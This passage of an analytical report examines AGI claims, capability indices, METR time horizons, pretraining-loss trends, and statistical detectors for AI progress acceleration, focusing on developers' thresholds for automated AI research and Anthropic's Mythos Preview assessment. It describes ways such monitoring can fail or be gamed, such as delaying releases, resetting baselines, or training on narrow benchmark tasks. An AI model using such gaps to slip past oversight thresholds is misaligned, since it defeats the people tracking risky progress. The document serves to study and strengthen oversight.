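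AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman agreed that the meaning of AGI is unsettled. He admired Alan Turing for avoiding the same difficulty in 1950 by replacing the question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test that people could carry out.

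The AGI Society, a research association, checked Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI and found that none of the tests is generally accepted. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 57.9 per cent on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. With an adapter, it achieved a near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, but the benchmark's designers warn that even a full score would not prove AGI. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set a pass mark in their proposal, which lists ten very different tasks and treats success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Other proposals concern abilities that nobody has tested in Astra.

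The comparison also had to separate Astra's abilities from those of other systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Counting the proof as evidence that Astra is generally intelligent would credit Astra with the stronger model's ability, although it could count as evidence of what the two systems can do together.

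Better test results would not end the disagreement. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that the first large language models were already general, if not very capable, because there was no fixed list of things a user could ask them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Both could accept all of Astra's scores and keep their positions. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has said that definitions of AGI blur as one gets close to it.

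### The case for keeping thresholds

A narrower threshold can avoid most of these problems. Ideally it is public, outsiders can check it, and everyone knows beforehand what will happen when a model crosses it. Anterola and colleagues illustrate this with two models from April 2026 and a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as "High" under its existing policy, added safeguards, set up a restricted-access programme for trusted users, and published the results against criteria it had fixed in advance.

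Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but this crossed no threshold because Anthropic's policy had none for cyberattacks. Anthropic still restricted the model to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, which it says its safety policy did not require. This response was stricter than OpenAI's, so a company can act well without a threshold. But outsiders could not have known in advance that Anthropic would restrict the model, and they would have had no commitment to hold it to if it had released the model to everyone. The lack of common thresholds also puts pressure on careful companies when a competitor adopts weaker ones.

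Many existing thresholds fall short of this ideal. Companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders can't inspect, and Anthropic's current policy no longer specifies which results would show that a model had crossed its biology thresholds. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum standard, measured the same way across companies, that individual companies could exceed. For cyberattacks, they propose enhanced safeguards for any model that completes the 32-step attack even once within 100 million tokens. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have met this condition.

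Such a rule would also need to specify the number of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. If it had made 100 attempts and failed them all, the upper limit would be about 3 per cent.

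## Following a capability trend and detecting a change in its rate

Most benchmarks soon become too easy for new models, as Anthropic's tests of AI research skills did, so tracking capability over several years requires combining many benchmarks on one scale.

### Building one scale from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model capability. The method gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale. It then predicts the model's score on the benchmark:

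score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *α* is the benchmark's slope and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and scores rise from near 0 to near 100 per cent over a small range of capability.

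Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 2, the best model scores 50 per cent, and capability rises by 0.55 a year. The formula predicts scores of 75, 90, 96 and 99 per cent over the next four years. Someone who watched only this benchmark would think progress was slowing, although capability rose by the same amount every year. Harder benchmarks, on which models still score in the middle of the range, would show the steady rise.

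Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The scale has no natural unit, and it has no natural zero because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore fixed one benchmark, a set of language puzzles called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ECI uses the same statistical model but rescales the numbers, which puts GPT-5 at about 150.

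The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume any trend over time. The best models' capability rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67). But a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared at the time of that forecast.

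### Looking for a bend in the line

To detect an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit two straight segments that meet at a breakpoint, the date when the trend's slope changes. They use a computer to find the date that best fits the data. They then divide the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio, and count a ratio above a chosen threshold as an alarm.

The researchers tested this detector on simulated data, so they knew when capability began to grow faster, but they did not give the detector that date. A typical simulation had about 60 new models a year and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a quarter of the benchmarks. Under moderate noise, the detector found a doubling of the rate within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four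 times as long. Detection was 27 per cent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The researchers were surprised that the size of the acceleration hardly mattered.

They also ran the detector on simulated data without any acceleration. It still reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. This is probably partly because the detector chooses the breakpoint itself, so it can pick a date after which a few models happened to do well.

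On real data, the detector found a breakpoint in spring 2024. Growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a slope ratio of 1.95, which is just under the threshold of 2 and so not strictly an alarm. If the true ratio were exactly 2, noisy estimates would fall below 2 about half the time, so the result is more useful as an estimate that growth roughly doubled than as a pass-or-fail result. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the ratio to about 1.7.

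Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the finding with a different method. It compares eight possible curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity, by how well each predicts results that were not used to fit it. A curve with a spurious bend usually predicts such results badly. Three of the study's four measures had accelerated: the ECI, METR's measure of task length and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best description was a separate line for reasoning models, which started with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

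Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, had not accelerated. WeirdML is a set of machine learning tasks that gives models five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions, but also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and training by trial and reward works well. The acceleration of 2024 was therefore real, but it may not have extended to work that is harder to check.

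### What an alarm is worth

The share of alarms that are right depends partly on how often accelerations happen, so a false alarm rate of 38 per cent does not mean that 62 per cent of alarms are right. Suppose an acceleration is under way in 10 per cent of the periods that a monitor checks, and the detector finds 90 per cent of them. Of 1,000 periods, 100 contain an acceleration, and the detector reports 90 of these. It also raises an alarm in 342 of the 900 periods without one. Only 90 of the 432 alarms, or 21 per cent, are right.

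| False alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance of an acceleration if there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 16% | 2.4% |

Under these assumptions, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. At the average false alarm rate, an alarm raises the probability of an acceleration from 10 to 21 per cent, while the absence of one lowers it to about 2 per cent. For half of alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 10 per cent.

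The 90 per cent is a guess, because Ho and colleagues report how long detection took and not how often it failed. The 10 per cent matters even more. A monitor who already thought an acceleration was as likely as not, for example because AI had taken over much of a developer's research, should be 70 per cent confident after an alarm at the average rate. A second alarm from independent data would raise the 21 per cent to 38. But two capability measures are rarely independent, since both may rely on programming tasks or respond to the same change in how developers train models.

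Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. Even an alarm that is right only one time in five can justify asking a developer for internal data, because asking takes little effort.

### Adding up small surprises

Ho and colleagues describe their detector as ad hoc and suggest that methods from sequential testing might do better. These methods update a running result with each new measurement instead of refitting the whole history. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a well-known one, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), in 1954, and factories use it to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment.

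CUSUM compares each reading with the value that the old trend predicts. The difference, divided by the usual size of the noise, is *z*. The method subtracts a small allowance *k*, so that ordinary noise does not build up, and adds the rest to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + *z* − *k*)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit set in advance. One slightly high reading adds little to the total, but a run of them raises it quickly.

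Suppose capability has been rising by 0.55 units a year, with noise of 0.05 units in each monthly reading. The allowance is 0.5 noise units and the limit is 5. The rate then doubles. If the noise happens to be zero, the next four readings are 0.9, 1.8, 2.8 and 3.7 noise units above the old trend. Subtracting the allowance from each and adding up the results gives running totals of 0.4, 1.8, 4.0 and 7.2, so the alarm comes in the fourth month. With a limit of 3, it would come in the third month, but false alarms would be more frequent. If the noise is normally distributed and the rate doesn't change, a limit of 3 gives a false alarm about once in 120 readings (ten years), and a limit of 5 about once in 930 (almost 80 years).

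These figures look far better than a false alarm rate of 38 per cent, but they depend on the monitor knowing the old rate exactly. If the true rate had always been 0.67, the upper end of Ho and colleagues' interval, the total would pass 5 in the tenth month even though the rate had not changed. The figures also depend on the errors in successive readings being unrelated, but successive models from one company often share training data and methods. If one scores too high for its real ability, the next probably will too.

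The biggest obstacle is having too few readings. OpenAI's record of its pretraining progress contains 13 models over about four years, or one every four months. At that pace, the alarm in the example would come in the eighth month instead of the fourth. Estimating the old rate and the noise also requires readings from before the change, and 13 models are hardly enough for that as well. Developers could provide more readings by testing checkpoints and internal models on the same tasks at regular intervals.

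A single jump can also trigger CUSUM, because every later reading stays above the old line even if growth has returned to its former pace. After an alarm, the monitor should restart the line from the new level. Readings that rise above the new line as well are evidence of acceleration.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, which expresses capability as a length of time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since agents usually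 finish much faster than people.

Time horizons and capability scores agree fairly well. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability scores account for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and a rise of 0.55 units corresponds to the time horizon doubling about every four months.

Confirming an acceleration in this measure can take a long time. Kwa and colleagues, who originally estimated a seven-month doubling time, noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, only six data points supported that suggestion. A later update with more models put the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months.

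By May 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. When it added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Even below that, some ranges depended on very few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original set had six tasks that took people two to four hours, mostly from hacking contests. A developer could have lengthened its model's measured time horizon by training on that kind of contest, without improving the model's general ability.

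METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026 and included much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. On this measure, growth has stayed close to its pace since 2024.

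Models did poorly on the judgement tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR has had similar doubts about its easily checked tasks before. One of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, reports that about half of the software changes that passed a leading benchmark's tests were not good enough for the maintainers to accept.

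*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so this gap alone doesn't discredit the trend. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, which is a more serious problem for monitoring. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasts, a trend based on benchmarks will overstate both the level of practical ability and its growth.

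### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, does not run out of hard questions in the way benchmarks do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own figures for this loss, also called log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that AI developers should use it to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, then averaging the results. If a model gave the correct token a probability of 50 per cent in one place and 25 per cent in another, the two values are 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04.

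Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two line segments to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token therefore rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and at a rate of about 17 per cent a year after it. At the new pace, OpenAI would match the previous three years' improvement in less than six months. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

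The ratio is less reliable than the finding that progress sped up, because the earlier slope was close to zero and a small change in it would change the ratio a lot. If the loss had been falling by 0.05 a year before the break, the ratio would be about 3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes a possible source of error in the earlier slope. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which could hide an improvement in the model and make the earlier line too flat. The article also reports a concern from Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, that the shape of the curve might come from the measurement. It considers this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

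The test text also comes from OpenAI's own software. A model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, would predict this text better without being better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026) varied the training data in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, and they avoided this measure because losses on one fixed text would not have given a fair comparison.

A real speed-up could also have a less alarming explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. The break coincides with a model that OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Catching up could account for most of the change. If the loss would normally have fallen by 0.05 a year, but stood still for two years and then made up all the lost ground in one, it would fall by 0.15 in that year,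 close to the observed rate, and then return to falling by 0.05 a year. This explanation will become much less plausible if OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the new rate well into 2027.

Data from other companies would also help. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which models learn by trial and reward. Lorica (2026) illustrates this in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* with GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

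OpenAI's loss data missed the acceleration of 2024, which came from reasoning models. In 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss showed a break that appeared in neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index. METR's hypothesis is that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Anyone who followed only one of these measures would have missed one of the two changes.

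### Who is accelerating

The ECI rose quickly in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks earlier. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the record had been rising by about 14 points a year, or two to three points every ten weeks. One release above the trend is not enough to show that the trend has accelerated.

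An industry-wide trend also combines companies whose rates of progress may change at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, separates the ECI by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and because its models led the field at the time, the industry's rate appeared to double too. Anthropic's rate did not change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up. Each company had doubled its pace once, so the industry as a whole did not speed up fourfold.

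Many people attribute Anthropic's faster progress to AI agents that help its researchers, which would be early evidence of the feedback loop in AI research. nostalgebraist suggests that the cause may instead be that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. A trend line can't distinguish between these causes, which matters for forecasting because a new training method may raise the rate once, while a feedback loop could keep raising it.

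### Weaknesses of the capability index

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can describe everything a model can do. Claude models score higher than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tend to do the reverse. If a model suddenly improved on two of 38 benchmarks, its overall score would barely change, even if those two measured a dangerous ability. Monitors can reduce this problem by checking which benchmark scores differ most from the formula's predictions.

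The estimated rate of progress does not depend much on any one benchmark. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, 95 per cent of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. They also checked whether models do better on benchmarks that developers like to advertise. The difference was 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress, and could have been due to chance. But these checks cannot detect a bias common to the whole collection, which leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The weight each benchmark gets is also partly arbitrary, because dividing one benchmark into two similar halves gives it about twice the influence.

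High scores may also overstate how well a model does real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores of any model.

The shortage of hard tests affects the index just as it affects time horizons. When every model scores near zero on a benchmark, its difficulty is hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones. Many older benchmarks are already too easy, so the estimate for the best model depends on the few in between, and one faulty benchmark among them could create or hide a bend in the trend. This problem is worst during a fast acceleration, when models may overtake new benchmarks before enough results exist to place them on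 the scale. The simulations included a steady supply of harder benchmarks, so they probably overstate how well the detector would work then.

Most public trends include only released models. OpenAI's figures contain a stronger internal model, which METR's researchers show on their chart but leave out of the fit. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which can include models the public has not seen. METR can take weeks to test a model and skips some important ones. Delays in release and testing add to the time the detector needs. If a company keeps a model internal for four months, testing takes another two weeks, and the detector needs three months of data, outsiders will learn of an acceleration more than seven months after it began.

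## Thresholds set on the rate of progress, and the case of Claude Mythos Preview

Trend monitoring becomes a threshold test when a developer decides in advance what rate of progress is too fast. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have such a threshold for automated AI research, where the danger is a feedback loop rather than a particular skill. In April 2026 Anthropic measured its own rate of progress and found that it had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

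### What the three thresholds require

Anterola and colleagues compared the companies' wording in July 2026. The dates in the table are those of the policies they used.

| Developer | Pace required | Duration | Compared with | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Twice as fast | One year | The pace expected without significant help from AI | Automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase |
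| OpenAI (April 2025) | Five times as fast | Several months | Progress in 2024 | The model causes the increase |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Substantially" faster | Not specified | Historical rates | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development |

OpenAI's example is a step as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, completed in four weeks, which implies that a step of that size would take about 20 weeks at the pace of 2024. Google DeepMind gives no number, so two people could look at the same curve and disagree about whether it meets the threshold. Its wording also covers only an acceleration that has already happened, while Anthropic's includes one the company expects.

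Anthropic measures the doubling by results, not effort. In its example, an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in all. A year at double the rate would bring two such gains, which multiply to 81-fold. Anthropic expects that doubling its staff would produce far less than this, because each further discovery takes more work.

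Anthropic's policy has a separate trigger for a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This trigger depends on the model's level of ability, so a model can meet it without any measured acceleration in progress.

OpenAI compares progress with a past period, which a monitor can measure, while Anthropic compares it with the pace it would expect if AI had contributed little, which nobody can observe. Suppose research is getting harder, so that progress on some index would have slowed from 16 points a year to 8 without AI, but AI's help keeps it at 16. The trend line stays straight, yet progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which is what Anthropic's threshold describes. This case is a counterexample to Anthropic's argument that if its overall progress has not accelerated, it can be reasonably sure that AI is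 not causing an acceleration.

The limits of two and five are closer than they look. A period of fast progress gains this much on the old trend:

extra progress = (speed relative to the trend − 1) × duration

Twice the normal speed for a year gives (2 − 1) × 1, or one year of extra progress. Five times the normal speed for three months gives (5 − 1) × 3/12, which is also one year. Anterola and colleagues show that this holds whether capability grows in a straight line or exponentially. The match depends on reading OpenAI's "several months" as three and on giving both companies the same baseline. If "several" means six, OpenAI's threshold requires two years of extra progress.

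### A common limit, and how Mythos Preview measures up

Anterola and colleagues propose a single minimum threshold for all companies, which a model crosses if it makes AI progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. They chose the higher of the two limits because they wanted a rule all three companies had already implicitly accepted. Individual companies could still set stricter limits.

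To apply the rule, an auditor takes a company's newest record-setting model and an earlier one released at least three months before. The auditor divides the difference in their capability scores by the time between them, then divides the result by the baseline rate:

ratio = (gain in score ÷ years between releases) ÷ baseline rate

Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, scored about 161 on Anthropic's index. Opus 4.6 was 61 days old, too recent for the three-month rule, so Anterola and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out on 24 November 2025. A gain of 16 points in 134 days is 43.6 points a year. Their baseline rate is 16.4 points a year, based on the 16-point gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet over 357 days. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well below the limit of 5. It would be 3.29 if the gain were measured from Opus 4.6.

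The scores are uncertain, partly because Anterola and colleagues had to read them off a chart. If each score has an independent error of 2 points, the 16-point gain has an error of about 2.8 points, which changes the ratio by about 0.5. The same errors in the baseline would increase the change in the ratio to about 0.7. An error of 2 points is realistic. In June, after refitting its index, Anthropic gave 158.9 as the highest score for any version of Mythos Preview. If the other scores had stayed the same, that would lower the ratio to 2.3.

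Errors of this size do not change the verdict, because Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the limit of 5. They would matter a great deal with a limit of 2, which the measured ratio exceeds by only about one standard error. However, Anthropic's version of that limit applies to a whole year. Mythos Preview made nearly 12 months of normal progress in a little over four months, a gain of about seven extra months. At that rate, Anthropic would have gained a full extra year by early July.

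The proposed rule has a gap. A company that progressed at four times the trend rate for a year would gain three extra years of progress, three times as much as Anthropic's threshold requires, without reaching the limit of 5. The two thresholds agree only at the speeds and durations used to define them. An auditor could close the gap by limiting extra progress directly, for instance to one year's worth within any 12 months.

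Another weakness is the use of release dates. Anterola and colleagues would prefer the date when a model became available inside the company, because a company could stay under the limit by delaying a release. An equal delay for every model wouldn't change the interval between them. But if Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back 30 days longer than Opus 4.5, the true interval would have been 104 days and the ratio 3.4.

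### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

A company could also recalculate the normal rate every year from recent data. Suppose progress is 16 points in the first year, then 32, 64 and 128. Each year's progress is twice the previous year's, so it never crosses a limit of 5 times the normal rate. Compared with the first year, the ratios are 2, 4 and 8, and progress crosses the limit in the fourth year. Anterola and colleagues therefore insist on a baseline from fixed dates.

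They do not specify which dates to use for the baseline. Anthropic's policy referred to 2018–2024 until version 3.0, while OpenAI's refers to 2024 alone. A longer period gives a more precise estimate of the rate of progress. If progress had already sped up by 2024, a baseline from that year alone is higher and harder to exceed.

The choice of baseline could decide the result. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress across the industry roughly doubled in spring 2024. Anterola and colleagues' baseline starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after that change. If the right baseline were half as large, Mythos Preview's ratio would rise from 2.66 to 5.3, which is over the limit. The case for halving the baseline is weak if each company has its own, since nostalgebraist's breakdown suggests that Anthropic did not speed up in 2024. The case is much stronger for an industry-wide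 baseline, which Anterola and colleagues mention as an alternative.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic introduced its own version of the capability index with Mythos Preview. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so outsiders cannot reproduce the scores or compare them with Epoch AI's. Anthropic calculated the slope ratio only from models that had set a company record, and tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

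The ratio of the later rate to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, mainly because so little data came after the break. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, but Mythos Preview was the only new model on the later line.

A single jump would produce ratios of this size without any lasting change in the rate. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. That trend alone would have added 2.3 points in the 61 days after Opus 4.6. Adding a one-off jump of 5.8 points brings the gain to 8.1, which looks like growth at 3.6 times the old rate. Over the 134 days since Opus 4.5, the same jump gives a ratio of 2.2. Both ratios fall within Anthropic's range. Anthropic said it did not know whether later models would continue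 the steeper trend.

Anthropic checked whether the upward bend was an artifact of the data. It removed groups of benchmarks and models, and refitted the index using only the data available at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at first. The bend remained, but its size varied considerably. Anthropic's greatest concern was the choice of benchmarks. Most were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score depended on the few hard ones.

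### Anthropic's reasons for deciding that AI was not the cause

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up. It gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace.

Anthropic relied most directly on interviews with the people who had made the advances behind Mythos Preview. They reported that the less capable AI models available at the time had given them no significant help. If they are right, that settles the question for the gains Anthropic could identify. But Anthropic says this is the evidence it is least able to support in public, because the research is commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail, but its account of their work covers tests of the model and includes no assessment of the interviews.

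Interviews can also miss help that is spread across many small tasks. A researcher knows who had the main idea, but may find it harder to say how many experiments would not have been run without AI-written code. Since earlier models already wrote much of Anthropic's code, such help could have mattered even if every important idea came from a person.

Anthropic also pointed out that the slope ratio measures past progress. The rise before Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models, so it did not show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up research. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause a larger one. It considers this a minor to moderate flaw in the assessment. Anthropic is right about what the ratio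 measures, but its argument is reassuring about the future only if the interviews are also correct. Anterola and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They call their own rule conservative because progress should be faster still once the new model is used in the research.

An external partner tested directly what Mythos Preview could contribute by giving it an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution needed five key insights. Mythos Preview found four, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, implement and test the same four. They warned that the problem suited AI unusually well, because it was clearly defined and gave quick feedback.

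In the first weeks of use, Anthropic's staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution, but one that was smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had carefully carried out a method that a person had specified. The follow-up is a useful check on enthusiasm, but Anthropic concedes that it focused on positive claims. It would not have found contributions that nobody noticed.

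The remaining reason concerned productivity. Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic argued that this did not mean research was going four times as fast, because promising ideas still need large amounts of computing power. It estimated that the pace of progress had risen by a factor of less than two, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one its staff reported.

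### How much a fourfold gain in productivity would matter

Redwood Research doubts both the fourfold figure and what Anthropic concluded from it. Its calculation starts with a strict definition. A fourfold speed-up of labour means that the company would be equally happy with no AI if its staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Computing power for experiments stays the same, so research speeds up by less than labour does:

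research speed = (labour speed-up)^*a*

Redwood Research's best guess for *a* is 0.55, so a fourfold speed-up of labour makes research 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which staff productivity does not affect. Overall progress is then ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times as fast as without AI.

The table applies this formula to other values of *a*. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

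| Value of *a* | Overall progress if labour is four times as fast | Labour speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1× | 3.7× |
| 0.55 | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.25 | 1.3× | 39× |

Anthropic's estimate implies that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold speed-up. In Redwood Research's formula, this corresponds to an *a* of about 0.25, just outside the range Redwood finds plausible. At the other end of that range, a true fourfold speed-up would already have more than doubled the pace of progress. How close Mythos Preview was to the threshold therefore depends on a number that Anthropic did not publish. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to release its model or let outsiders review it.

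Redwood Research also thinks the fourfold figure is far too high. It estimates, with low confidence, that AI made Anthropic's labour about 1.55 times as fast, which by the formula above would make overall progress about 18 per cent faster. It therefore agrees with Anthropic that the pace had probably not doubled, but it thinks Anthropic's argument would fail if the staff's answers meant what they seemed to mean. If it came to believe the fourfold figure, it would cut its median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years to about 1.3.

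The staff may have meant something else. A programmer who would need four times as long to do this week's tasks without AI could report a fourfold gain. But some of those tasks may be worth doing only because AI makes them quick, and then the company would lose much less than three quarters of its useful work if it gave up AI. Quadrupling the staff would have a different effect again, because adding people helps less than having the same people work faster.

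The system card for Mythos Preview did not describe the survey question or how carefully people had answered it. Anthropic's later card for Opus 4.7 gave some of these details. The survey was an informal poll on the company's internal chat, open to anyone there, with 130 responses. People chose from a list of options, with a 1.25-fold gain as a worked example. Anthropic warned that quick answers to this kind of question are unlikely to be reliable. Redwood Research would prefer that an outside organisation interview well-informed staff at several companies, using the same precisely worded questions.

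### Whether the cause should matter

Anthropic counts only acceleration that comes from AI, since a threshold on the overall pace of progress would also respond to more staff, better tools or more computing power. This makes sense if the purpose is to detect a feedback loop.

Anterola and colleagues also want to investigate causes. They suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks are improving unusually fast and whether the company has suddenly increased its computing power. But they argue that a rate threshold can be appropriate even when nobody is sure of the cause, because faster progress increases the other risks from AI whether people or machines are responsible for it. It leaves less time to improve safeguards against cyberattacks, for example. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview's hacking ability to restrict the model, even though it attributed the model's progress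 to people.

The two views lead to different burdens of proof. A rule that ignores causes requires a company above the limit to act, whereas Anthropic's rule lets the company first argue, using evidence that only it holds, that something other than automation caused the acceleration. Anthropic's April 2026 wording makes the threshold somewhat easier to meet, because automation has only to be a plausible cause. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview under the previous version, which referred to acceleration "for reasons related to the automation of AI R&D".

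### What the later models showed

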